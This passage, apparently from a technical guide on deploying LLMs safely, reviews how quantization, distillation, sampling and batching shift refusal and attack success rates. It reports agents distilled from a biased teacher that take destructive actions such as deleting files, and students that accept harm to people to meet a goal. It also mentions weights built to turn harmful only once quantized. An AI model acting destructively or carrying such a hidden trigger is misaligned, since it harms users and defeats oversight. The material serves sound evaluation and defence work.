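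Remedies based on this logic have had mixed success. Using separate scales for groups of 64 channels cut Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B's losses were still 88.2% with a 4-bit cache. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its losses to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. The diagnostic test meant to pick the right remedy takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. It gave Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B similar scores but recommended different fixes, so a deployer should still test the repaired system.

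### Why audits disagree

Both 2026 audits tested Llama-3.2-3B. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found that its AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests over 20 points less often. Kaya found no significant change in compliance for the AWQ build and a 5.2-point drop for the GPTQ build. The two studies made their builds with different software, and one sent mostly direct requests while the other sent jailbreaks. Results reported under the same model and method names can therefore come from different builds and tests of different behavior.

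Even within one study, the safest method depends on the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) sent 1,067 difficult safety questions to builds of two models. They compared AWQ with QUIK, which leaves the most important parts of each matrix unrounded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies was 93.1% for the original, 93.3% for the 4-bit QUIK build and 89.5% for AWQ. For Mistral-7B, AWQ was safer than QUIK, with 84.8% for the original, 76.4% for QUIK and 83.1% for AWQ. A 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B made with AQLM scored 89.0%, more than four points higher than one of the study's 4-bit builds.

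Small models can also produce nonsense when quantized, which makes compliance labels less reliable. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), a plain 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to comply with 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7% for the original. But 42% of the copy's replies were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3.1% of the original's, so some of the extra "compliance" may be garbled text. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and whether its compliance rose or fell depended on the build and the test. In the plain 4-bit copy, compliance rose by 11.0 percentage points on deceptive requests and 4.3 points on harmful ones, while in the AWQ copy it fell by 3.7 points on harmful ones. With 300 prompts per test, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

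The original model's safety limits how much quantization can change its refusal rate. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to become safer, and if its refusals are firm, a small disturbance changes few of them. An audit may therefore find almost no change in such a model but a large change in a borderline one.

The choice of judge also matters here. Agnihotri and colleagues report that full-precision Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests under one judge and 35.9% under another, although other parts of the setup also differed. At 4 bits, compliance was 4.3 points higher in the first case and 8.2 points higher in the second.

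Some audits also measure the effects of more than rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 25.1% of the time at full precision, 42.4% with 4-bit AWQ and 39.1% with 8-bit AWQ, under the same decoding settings. Rounding alone is unlikely to produce such similar 4-bit and 8-bit results, because 8-bit steps are much finer. The 8-bit figure is still a reason not to assume that every 8-bit build is safe.

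### Where the shortcuts fail

Perplexity, the most common check, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It catches builds that are broken outright, such as Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, which predicted text so badly that he excluded it. But perplexity averages over every token, while a refusal may depend on only a few. Applying half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B raised its perplexity by about 0.5% and lowered its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

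A rise in perplexity can also be a false alarm. Of the formats Kaya tested, MXFP4 raised perplexity the most in all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's harm rate unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that a 3-bit cache raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 31, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

Quality scores are not a reliable guide to safety for the nine builds in Kadadekar's table, and changing the threshold would not fix this. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

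Checking whether a model's refusal direction survives quantization is another shortcut that can mislead. In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on this one direction in the internal activations. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each prompt's activations moved along the direction. Qwen2.5-3B's activations moved further away from refusal on jailbreak prompts, where its behavior didn't change, than in the setting where it did. Doubling Llama-3.2-3B's error produced that model's largest increase in refusals but moved its activations away from refusal.

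Multiple-choice safety tests measure whether a model can identify the safe answer, not whether it refuses unsafe requests. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed. Its share of safe replies fell from 93.1% to 63.3%, but its score on the multiple-choice test SafetyBench stayed at 73.9%.

The most useful shortcut is to check how refusals are worded. Kadadekar observed that damaged builds tend to lose their standard opening phrases, and combined four measures of wording into a score. The score flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. However, Kadadekar set the thresholds on the same builds, so performance on new ones is unknown. The score also requires both models' replies to harmful prompts, and once an evaluator has those, labeling them takes little extra work.

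### Quantization designed to keep refusals

Standard methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary text. Safety-aware methods give extra weight to what alignment training changed. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust the weights before rounding so as to minimize

KL( aligned ‖ quantized ) − α KL( pre-trained ‖ quantized )

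The first term pulls the quantized model toward the aligned model, and the second pushes it away from the model before alignment. The method computes the first term over the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second over the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most during alignment.

With α = 0.75 and both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench. It scored 57.5 without the second term, and the full-precision model scored 62.6. The variant with the best perplexity scored 58.0, another sign that the two goals differ. For Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best standard method was only 0.3 points. Because SafetyBench can miss a complete loss of refusal, these scores are weak evidence about how the models respond to harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also measured attack success for Qwen2-7B, and their method did best on that measure too.

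The formula's target differs from the policy the evaluator tested. Suppose the aligned model complies with a request 10% of the time and the pre-trained model 80%. If both terms covered the same tokens, the formula with α = 0.75 would keep rewarding lower compliance until it reached zero. The method can only change how the weights are rounded, which limits how far compliance can fall. But a build that refuses more often than the aligned model could also refuse more harmless requests, so over-refusal needs a separate test.

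Other methods keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and round the rest. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) choose these weights by comparing each weight's effect on a safety loss with its effect on general ability. They also found that quantization damaged safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, which an English-only test would miss.

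Chen and colleagues used a similar approach to lower AWQ's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the original rate. The size of the resulting model depends on how many weights stay at 16 bits. Their default setting elsewhere treats 60% of weights as critical. If they used it here too, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit copy.

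Quantization can make a model safer than the version it came from. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, often because the data included harmful examples. They chose the rounding settings so that the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests moved apart again. The average share of harmful replies fell from 37.3% after fine-tuning to 7.6% after this 8-bit quantization. Testing only the full-precision model would have overstated how often the quantized build gives harmful replies.

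### Training with the rounding in place

A developer can avoid much of the gap by including low precision in training. In quantization-aware training, each step works as follows:

1. The software rounds a high-precision copy of the weights.
2. The model computes its outputs with the rounded weights.
3. The software works out how to improve those outputs and applies the change to the high-precision copy.

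Each update therefore improves the model as it will run after rounding. If the developer also does the safety training this way, and the server uses the same number format and decoding settings, the trained policy is the deployed policy.

Training at low precision preserves refusals only if the training covers safety. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless conversations using two low-precision methods. At 4 bits, attack success rose from 0.3% to 16.9% with LLM-QAT and to 42.3% with QLoRA, which trains small high-precision add-ons to a rounded model. The figures were almost the same at 8 bits (15.1% and 41.7%), so the extra training probably did more damage than the rounding. When the training data consisted of ten harmful or manipulative examples, attack success at 4 bits rose to 71–85%.

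Chen and colleagues then trained the quantized models for safety by teaching them to prefer the original model's reply to each prompt over the quantized model's. Attack success fell to 1.6% for the LLM-QAT build and 2.4% for the QLoRA build. Ordinary preference training achieved nearly the same rates (1.5% and 2.4%). The main advantage of their method, which updates only the critical weights, was that it took an eighth to a third as much computing time. These results suggest that safety training on the quantized model works, at least for direct harmful requests to an older model.

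The benefit disappears if someone quantizes the model again. For example, a deployer who merges QLoRA's adapters into the weights and quantizes the result creates a new build with new rounding error.

### Choose and test a build

An 8-bit build is the safer starting point if memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, and no 8-bit GGUF build in Kadadekar's audit moved judged refusal by more than 2.6 points. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M has the best record in these two audits, but neither audit found a property that predicts how it will behave on another model.

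Rounding can also be exploited deliberately, since an attacker can publish weights that behave well at full precision and harmfully once quantized.

To test a build:

- Run the original and the quantized build on the same software with the same prompt format. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of rounding with those of the program.
- Include an 8-bit copy as a control for churn.
- Use direct harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests written in the same style as the jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B's new refusals of harmless requests would not have appeared in a test with plainly worded ones.
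- Turn on the cache format that the server will use, and include long conversations and every language the service supports.
- Label incoherent replies separately, especially for models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters.
- After comparing several builds, confirm the chosen one on new prompts.
- Repeat the test after any change in the quantization method, group size, calibration text or conversion software, even if the build's name and size stay the same.

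## Check the distilled model

Distillation produces new weights, whereas quantization changes weights that an evaluator may already have tested. Developers use distillation to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one can, or to teach a chat model to reason. The student often begins as a chat model that has already had safety training. A deployer may therefore have safety results for the teacher and for the student before distillation, but neither can replace a test of the finished student.

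### Three ways to train a student

The simplest method is to collect a teacher's replies to a set of prompts and train the student to make those replies more likely. This needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed model. The developer can filter the replies before training, for example by keeping only the winners of best-of-n selection.

A developer who has the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match them at every position in a text. These probabilities contain more information than a single reply. If the teacher would begin with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, a sampled reply shows only one of those openings.

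In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its own token probabilities for the same text. The student therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it makes, including ones that the teacher's replies would rarely contain.

The details of the training objective can affect refusals, as Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* One choice is the direction of the KL divergence. For each candidate token v, training pushes the student's score up or down in proportion to

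- t(v) − s(v), when it minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student)
- s(v) × [ ln( t(v) / s(v) ) + KL(student ‖ teacher) ], when it minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher)

Here t(v) and s(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, and the first token determines whether the model refuses. The push toward refusal is about 0.95 under the first formula and 0.01 under the second, because the second multiplies everything by the student's own probability. A student that almost never refuses could therefore be very slow to learn to refuse. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the effect with programming interfaces that were new to the student, not with refusals.

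Another choice is whether to compare the two models' next tokens or their whole replies. Comparing whole replies favors openings after which the models happen to agree. In effect, the target probability for each token becomes proportional to

t(v) × exp( −KL after v )

where "KL after v" is the divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations once v is on the page. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models usually agree on how to finish them, while a long helpful answer leaves more room to differ. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5% of the time, and the divergence is 1 nat after the opening of a refusal and 6 nats after the opening of an answer. The student's target is then to refuse 97% of the time.

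Something similar happened when Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student trained on whole replies refused nearly all of them. It also refused nearly all the harmful requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that included only those. Training on next tokens moved both refusal rates toward the teacher's.

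### Why the teacher's result does not carry over

To limit how far the student's harm rate can differ from the teacher's, an evaluator needs a limit on the distance between them. The training loss doesn't supply one. When the student learns from sampled replies, its average loss is

H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the teacher's own replies. A developer who sees only text can't tell how much of the loss is entropy, and so can't tell how close the student has come.

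If the developer has token probabilities, they can calculate the divergence, but only on the distillation prompts. A student could match its teacher perfectly on 15,000 ordinary instructions and still comply with every harmful request, and the developer couldn't detect this from the training loss.

Harmful prompts are often missing from the distillation set. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who copies a medical model using answers that contain no refusals or safety labels. A developer who distills only mathematics or coding answers gets similar data with no bad intent. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation focus on whether the student kept the teacher's abilities and don't check whether it also kept the teacher's safety behavior.

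Comparing the wording of replies is not enough either. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that a student's answer can be close in meaning to the teacher's and still leave out a refusal or a warning. The paper proposes measuring policy disagreement, which compares the labels that one fixed evaluator gives to the teacher's and student's replies. For harm labels, this is the churn described earlier, with the teacher as the baseline.

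### Ordinary data can weaken the student's refusals

A student may also lose safety training it had before distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family. The loss weighted the dataset's reference replies and the teacher's token probabilities equally.

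The researchers formatted the training text either with the chat template (the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's) or as plain text. The main tests always used the chat template, as a deployed chatbot would. The table shows attack success rates.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
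| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The teacher probably contributed little to the largest rise, 35.32 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies, with no teacher, raised the rate by 37.14 points. As with the low-precision training described earlier, further training on harmless data was probably enough to weaken Gemma's refusals.

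The Llama student's rise of 17.63 points on HarmBench shows that plain text doesn't always protect a student, but the size of the rise is doubtful. When the researchers used the chat template only for the teacher, the student scored 11.4%, slightly below the original model. When they left out the start- and end-of-turn markers during testing, the rise shrank to 1.1 points. Putting half the training examples in the chat template should have done more damage than putting none in it, but it did less (23.1%). Since the result changes this much with small changes in format, it may also vary between training runs.

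Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template when safety is the main concern. This reduces the gain in instruction following and seems to hide part of the damage to safety. When they tested without the chat template, the students trained on plain text complied with SORRY-Bench requests 12.7–21.1 points more often than the original models did. Users could encounter that higher compliance in a service that lets them send raw text to the model.

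Checking the refusal direction would not have caught the Llama student's problem. The direction kept a cosine similarity of 0.97 after distillation on plain text, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before. Kadadekar saw the same kind of undetected problem in quantized builds.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

The teacher can also introduce problems. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher obsessed with cats that writes sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers becomes obsessed with cats too. If unsafe habits can be passed on the same way, inspecting the training data won't reliably find them.

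Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this with AI agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file it could have archived. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never call for deletion. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "remov" or "wipe". They trained a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.

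The test tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, were ambiguous. A control student learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions.

| | Original model | Control student | Student of the biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action first, one-step plan | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Destructive action first, several steps | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
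| Something destroyed by the end, several steps | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The headline rise of 34.3 points compares the student with the original model on one-step plans. Part of this rise comes from the training format, which taught the students to write short plans for immediate action. The fairer figure is the 20.0 points by which the biased teacher's student exceeded the control in the multi-step test, where agents could investigate before acting.

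The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on one-step plans. All three are well above the original's 1.2%, so the shift in these runs is hard to dismiss. But a standard 95% interval for the average over training runs, based on three values this far apart, would stretch from zero to 99%. An AI auditor found one suspicious plan among the 1,200 that had passed the filter, and retraining without it raised the lowest rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

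The students still obeyed most explicit prohibitions. On tasks that forbade destruction, they acted destructively 0–3% of the time in nearly every setting, so a test with only explicit prohibitions would have missed the problem.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect across model families when students trained on ordinary answers to science questions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same questions, and the researchers trained students with different base models on only the correct answers. In ManagerBench, an agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B,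 the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

The researchers tried several ways to remove the difference:

- They left out of the training loss the tokens on which the two teachers would have written different words, about 2% of the total. The gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite.
- They had other models rewrite the answers. The gap changed in size but remained in every combination of rewriter and student.
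- They gave the students safety training afterward, using pairs of better and worse replies. The gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B narrowed from about 15 points to 13 for Qwen and from 17 to 7 for Granite.

Safety training still helped after Granite had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, raising its harm avoidance from 28.1% to 65.5%. That is well above the 44.7% scored by the unmodified teacher's student before safety training. On-policy distillation didn't prevent the teacher's effect on the student either, even though the student wrote all the text itself.

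A refusal benchmark would not have detected this trait. Before the safety training, both students of the harm-accepting teacher had slightly lower attack success on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench than students of the unmodified teacher. The trait concerns what an agent chooses when its goal conflicts with someone's welfare, and those benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Sometimes a fault is easier to see in the teacher's actions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) compared students of two teachers, one of which tended to violate a policy after seeing correct precedents. That teacher's students also violated the policy, while the other teacher's students were fully safe. The two training sets differed only in the recorded actions.

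A student may not inherit its teacher's faults. Dang and colleagues, like Tang and Yen, built their teachers to have strong, narrow tendencies, and an ordinary teacher's may be weaker. When Tang and Yen used Mistral teachers instead of Qwen ones, the effect was smaller and less consistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the original effect depends on the settings of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, and that it disappears when developers train all the weights. It also depends on details such as whether a system prompt is present. Dang and colleagues used LoRA, and Tang and Yen also trained adapters, so it is not yet clear whether the safety effects occur when all the weights are trained.

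### Students that learn to reason

Many open reasoning models are distilled from larger ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models of similar origin made by distillation, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, or reinforcement learning. The table shows averages for the distilled models.

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
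|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |

Distillation kept toxicity closest to the baseline. Fine-tuning on reasoning raised it to 41.9% and reinforcement learning to 31.4%. Fine-tuning left stereotyping at 4.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 14.4%. The averages for each training method cover different models, which may explain some of the differences.

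The distilled models were also much worse at refusing harmful requests. On a set of adversarial prompts, their safety score was 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models. A single overall score would be misleading because a model can leak less private data and refuse harmless questions more often, yet still comply with harmful requests more often.

Some of this gap may come from the models the students were built from. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from a mathematics model, while the baseline here is a chat model. A deployer can use the comparison to see what changes when one model replaces the other, but not to measure how much safety the distillation removed.

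KL divergence from the chat model, which Kini and colleagues suggest as a warning sign, worked poorly for toxicity. On neutral prompts, it was 357 nats for a small distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning, although toxicity rose about five times as much on average with reinforcement learning.

### Distillation meant to restore safety

Developers also use distillation to make models safer, since students can pick up a teacher's habits, but copying a safe teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on them. On a separate multilingual test, attacks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate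 rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after training, and repeated runs averaged 19.7%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rise of 1.4 points was not significant.

One likely cause is the kind of reply o1-mini gave. A judge model classified a third of o1-mini's replies as borderline, meaning they discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A small student model may learn to discuss such subjects without learning to do so carefully. Removing those replies reduced the harm and made two of the models safer than before, although their mathematics scores still fell.

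A stronger teacher doesn't reliably give a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on several teachers' written reasoning about safety policies. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies, but students of larger teachers were not consistently safer. For many prompts that drew an unsafe reply, more than half of the eight sampled replies were safe. The unsafe replies tended to be those closest to the student's behavior before this training, which suggests that the new reasoning did not fully replace the old behavior.

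On-policy distillation has produced better results. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that had learned from safety-focused text throughout its pretraining. The student wrote replies to prompts from that text, and the teacher corrected them token by token. The researchers then gave this student and a comparison model ordinary safety training. When they later fine-tuned both on school mathematics, attack success rose by 5.00 points for the distilled student and 11.58 for the comparison model. The student also kept most of its general ability, scoring 48.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for the teacher. Training the student on the teacher's own replies worked less well.

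A student doesn't have to inherit its teacher's over-refusal, either. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students showed no over-refusal on the same set. The contrast with the whole-reply training described earlier suggests the training method can matter as much as the teacher.

Repairing a model that has already lost its safety training is harder, because the repair can also remove the skill that the developer wanted. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, address this with two teachers. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, which raised attack success to 62.1%. The repair works as follows:

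1. The developer labels each training example as harmful or as part of the task.
2. For harmful examples, the student matches the token probabilities of the original, safe model.
3. For task examples, it matches those of the fine-tuned model.

Attack success fell to 2.4%, and accuracy on database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. The same repair reduced attack success from 61.6% to 7.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3% to 5.3% on Gemma-2-9B.

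The result for Llama depends on the prompt format. The table shows attack success when the attacker trained the harmful behavior in the model's own chat format.

| Model | Tested in its own chat format | Tested in a minimal format |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the attack | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Repaired in its own chat format | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Repaired in the minimal format | 35.6% | 28.3% |

The repair brought the student close to its safety teacher in both formats, since the original model already failed 18.6% of the time in the format where the repaired student failed 19.7%. Guo and colleagues instead treat the 19.7% as evidence that users can undo the repair by switching the format. The more serious limit, shown in the last row, is that a developer who repairs the model in the wrong format leaves it far less safe than the original. Quadrupling the training data lowered the 35.6% failure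 rate only to 26.0%.

Despite the paper's title, the published procedure trains on text from a dataset, not on the student's own samples, so it provides little evidence about on-policy distillation. It also requires a copy of the original model. The study did not measure over-refusal or test for traits like those in *Imprinting*, which could pass to the student through the task examples because the compromised model is the teacher for them. A version with a clean task teacher had the same attack success rate of 2.4%, but a test of refusals might not detect such a trait.

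### What to test and record

- **The finished student.** It needs a full safety evaluation at its deployed settings, with harmful, adversarial and harmless requests. Running the student's starting checkpoint on the same prompts shows what distillation removed. If users can send text without the chat template, the evaluation should include that format.
- **Choices as well as refusals.** An agent needs ambiguous tasks in which a harmful shortcut is available and nobody has forbidden it.
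- **The teacher.** A fault in the teacher is a reason to look for the same fault in the student. A clean result is weaker evidence, since o1-mini was safer than all three of its students.
- **Several training seeds.** A test of one student covers only that student. To make a claim about the recipe, a developer has to train and test several. If a third of runs produced an unsafe student, three runs would miss the problem 30% of the time and eight runs about 4% of the time.
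- **A control student.** Training another student in the same way from a teacher without the suspected trait separates the teacher's influence from the effect of further training.
- **The origin of the data.** The record should name the teacher's exact version and its own training history, the prompts, the sampling settings, the prompt format, the student's starting checkpoint and whether training changed all the weights. Rules on derived models may turn on the same facts.
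- **What the filters removed.** Dang and colleagues' filter discarded 39–84% of the biased teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. A high rejection rate is a warning about the teacher, even if every remaining example looks harmless.

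## Check combined changes and the model actually served

A deployed system often combines several of these changes. For example, it may be a distilled student model, quantized to 4 bits, that samples at a temperature of 0.7. The combination may be unsafe even if each change passes its own test, because one change can alter the effect of another. Testing the combination helps only if users receive the same system that the evaluator tested.

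### When two changes interact

Suppose an evaluator has measured attack success in three of these four cells.

| | Greedy decoding | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5% | 7% |
| 4-bit build | 8% | ? |

Quantization alone adds 3 points and temperature alone adds 2. The effects are additive if the last cell is 10%, sub-additive if it is lower, and compounding if it is higher.

Under the softmax formula, the combined effect of rounding and sampling at T = 1 can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time at T = 1, and rounding to 4 bits multiplies the odds of compliance by seven. Both builds still refuse under greedy decoding, so a greedy test of the 4-bit build finds no change. But at T = 1 that build complies 6.6% of the time, while the separate effects add up to only 1%. If rounding instead raises compliance at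 T = 1 from 40% to 60%, the greedy rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The separate effects then add up to 140%, while the combined rate is 60%.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. Attack success stayed the same or fell in the 4-bit builds of seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperature mainly made decisions less stable, with the flip rate reaching 53.0% at T = 1 even where average attack success changed only modestly.

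The two changes mostly did not compound. The study's index of compounding ran from −0.195 to +0.045, where negative values mean the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If the index is a share of replies, the worst combination produced harmful replies 4.5 percentage points more often than that sum, which is more than many deployers would accept. The 8-bit builds used GPTQ and the 4-bit builds used AWQ, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of bits from that of the quantization method.

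The result does not extend to best-of-n selection, lossy verification, distillation or temperatures above 1. Nor does it cover quantization of the attention cache, which Xu and colleagues call a production default. The effects of some of these changes could compound strongly. If quantization raises a harm rate from 0.1% to 0.3% without best-of-n selection, it raises the rate from 1.6% to 4.7% under best-of-16 with a scorer that prefers harmful replies.

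A deployer therefore needs to test the full combination. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an independent analysis of serving optimizations, adds up separately measured effects of quantization and concurrency, but acknowledges that nobody validated the assumption that these effects add. Five on/off changes give 32 combinations, so testing all of them is rarely practical. If the deployed combination fails, the evaluator can remove one change at a time to look for the cause.

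Some changes are made together, so measuring the effect of each requires a control. To separate the effect of new training data from that of the fine-tuning process, which included quantization and adapters, Fraser and colleagues ran the same process on text the model itself had written. By the end, safety had fallen only slightly, far less than with new data, so the process alone explained little of the damage.

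### Why the same settings can give different text

Even with every setting fixed, a server may give different answers to the same prompt. As with the two engines in training, this happens because rounded sums depend on the order of addition. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

This order can change with the server's load. A busy server groups requests into batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* as calling this varying load the primary cause. The post also shows that the GPU does not change the order at random, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000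 times gives identical results.

Hardware and number formats can also affect a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability fluctuated under greedy decoding. The typical fluctuation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and below 0.1 in FP16, which rounds more finely. Outputs from mixture-of-experts models can also vary because, when each expert has limited capacity, other users' tokens can affect which experts process a request.

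When the top tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can change the generated text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts.

### How often this changes a safety label

Most of these differences do not change the safety label. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of 1 to 32, with greedy decoding. Automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of capability comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases and judged 17 to be real changes, since many of the others were refusals with new wording. That lowers the estimate for safety to about 0.16%. Only one person did the review, and it could not find real changes that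 the scorer missed, only remove false ones.

Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Models whose text changed more often also had more label changes (correlation 0.91). This is partly inevitable, because a fixed scorer gives identical text the same label. The type of alignment training did not predict the rate.

The changes had no consistent direction. In the 15-model study, 159 labels moved toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 changes went toward compliance. That test found no overall shift, but it could reliably detect only shifts of at least 4.7 points. Kadadekar also confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

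Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size can remove the effect. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. Ordinary vLLM changed 22 of the labels again, while its batch-invariant mode changed no labels or text. The test covered one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and three small models.

The greedy flip rates that Larsen reported, 5–12%, are much higher, partly because he compared five runs with three possible labels.

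### A model name does not fix the system

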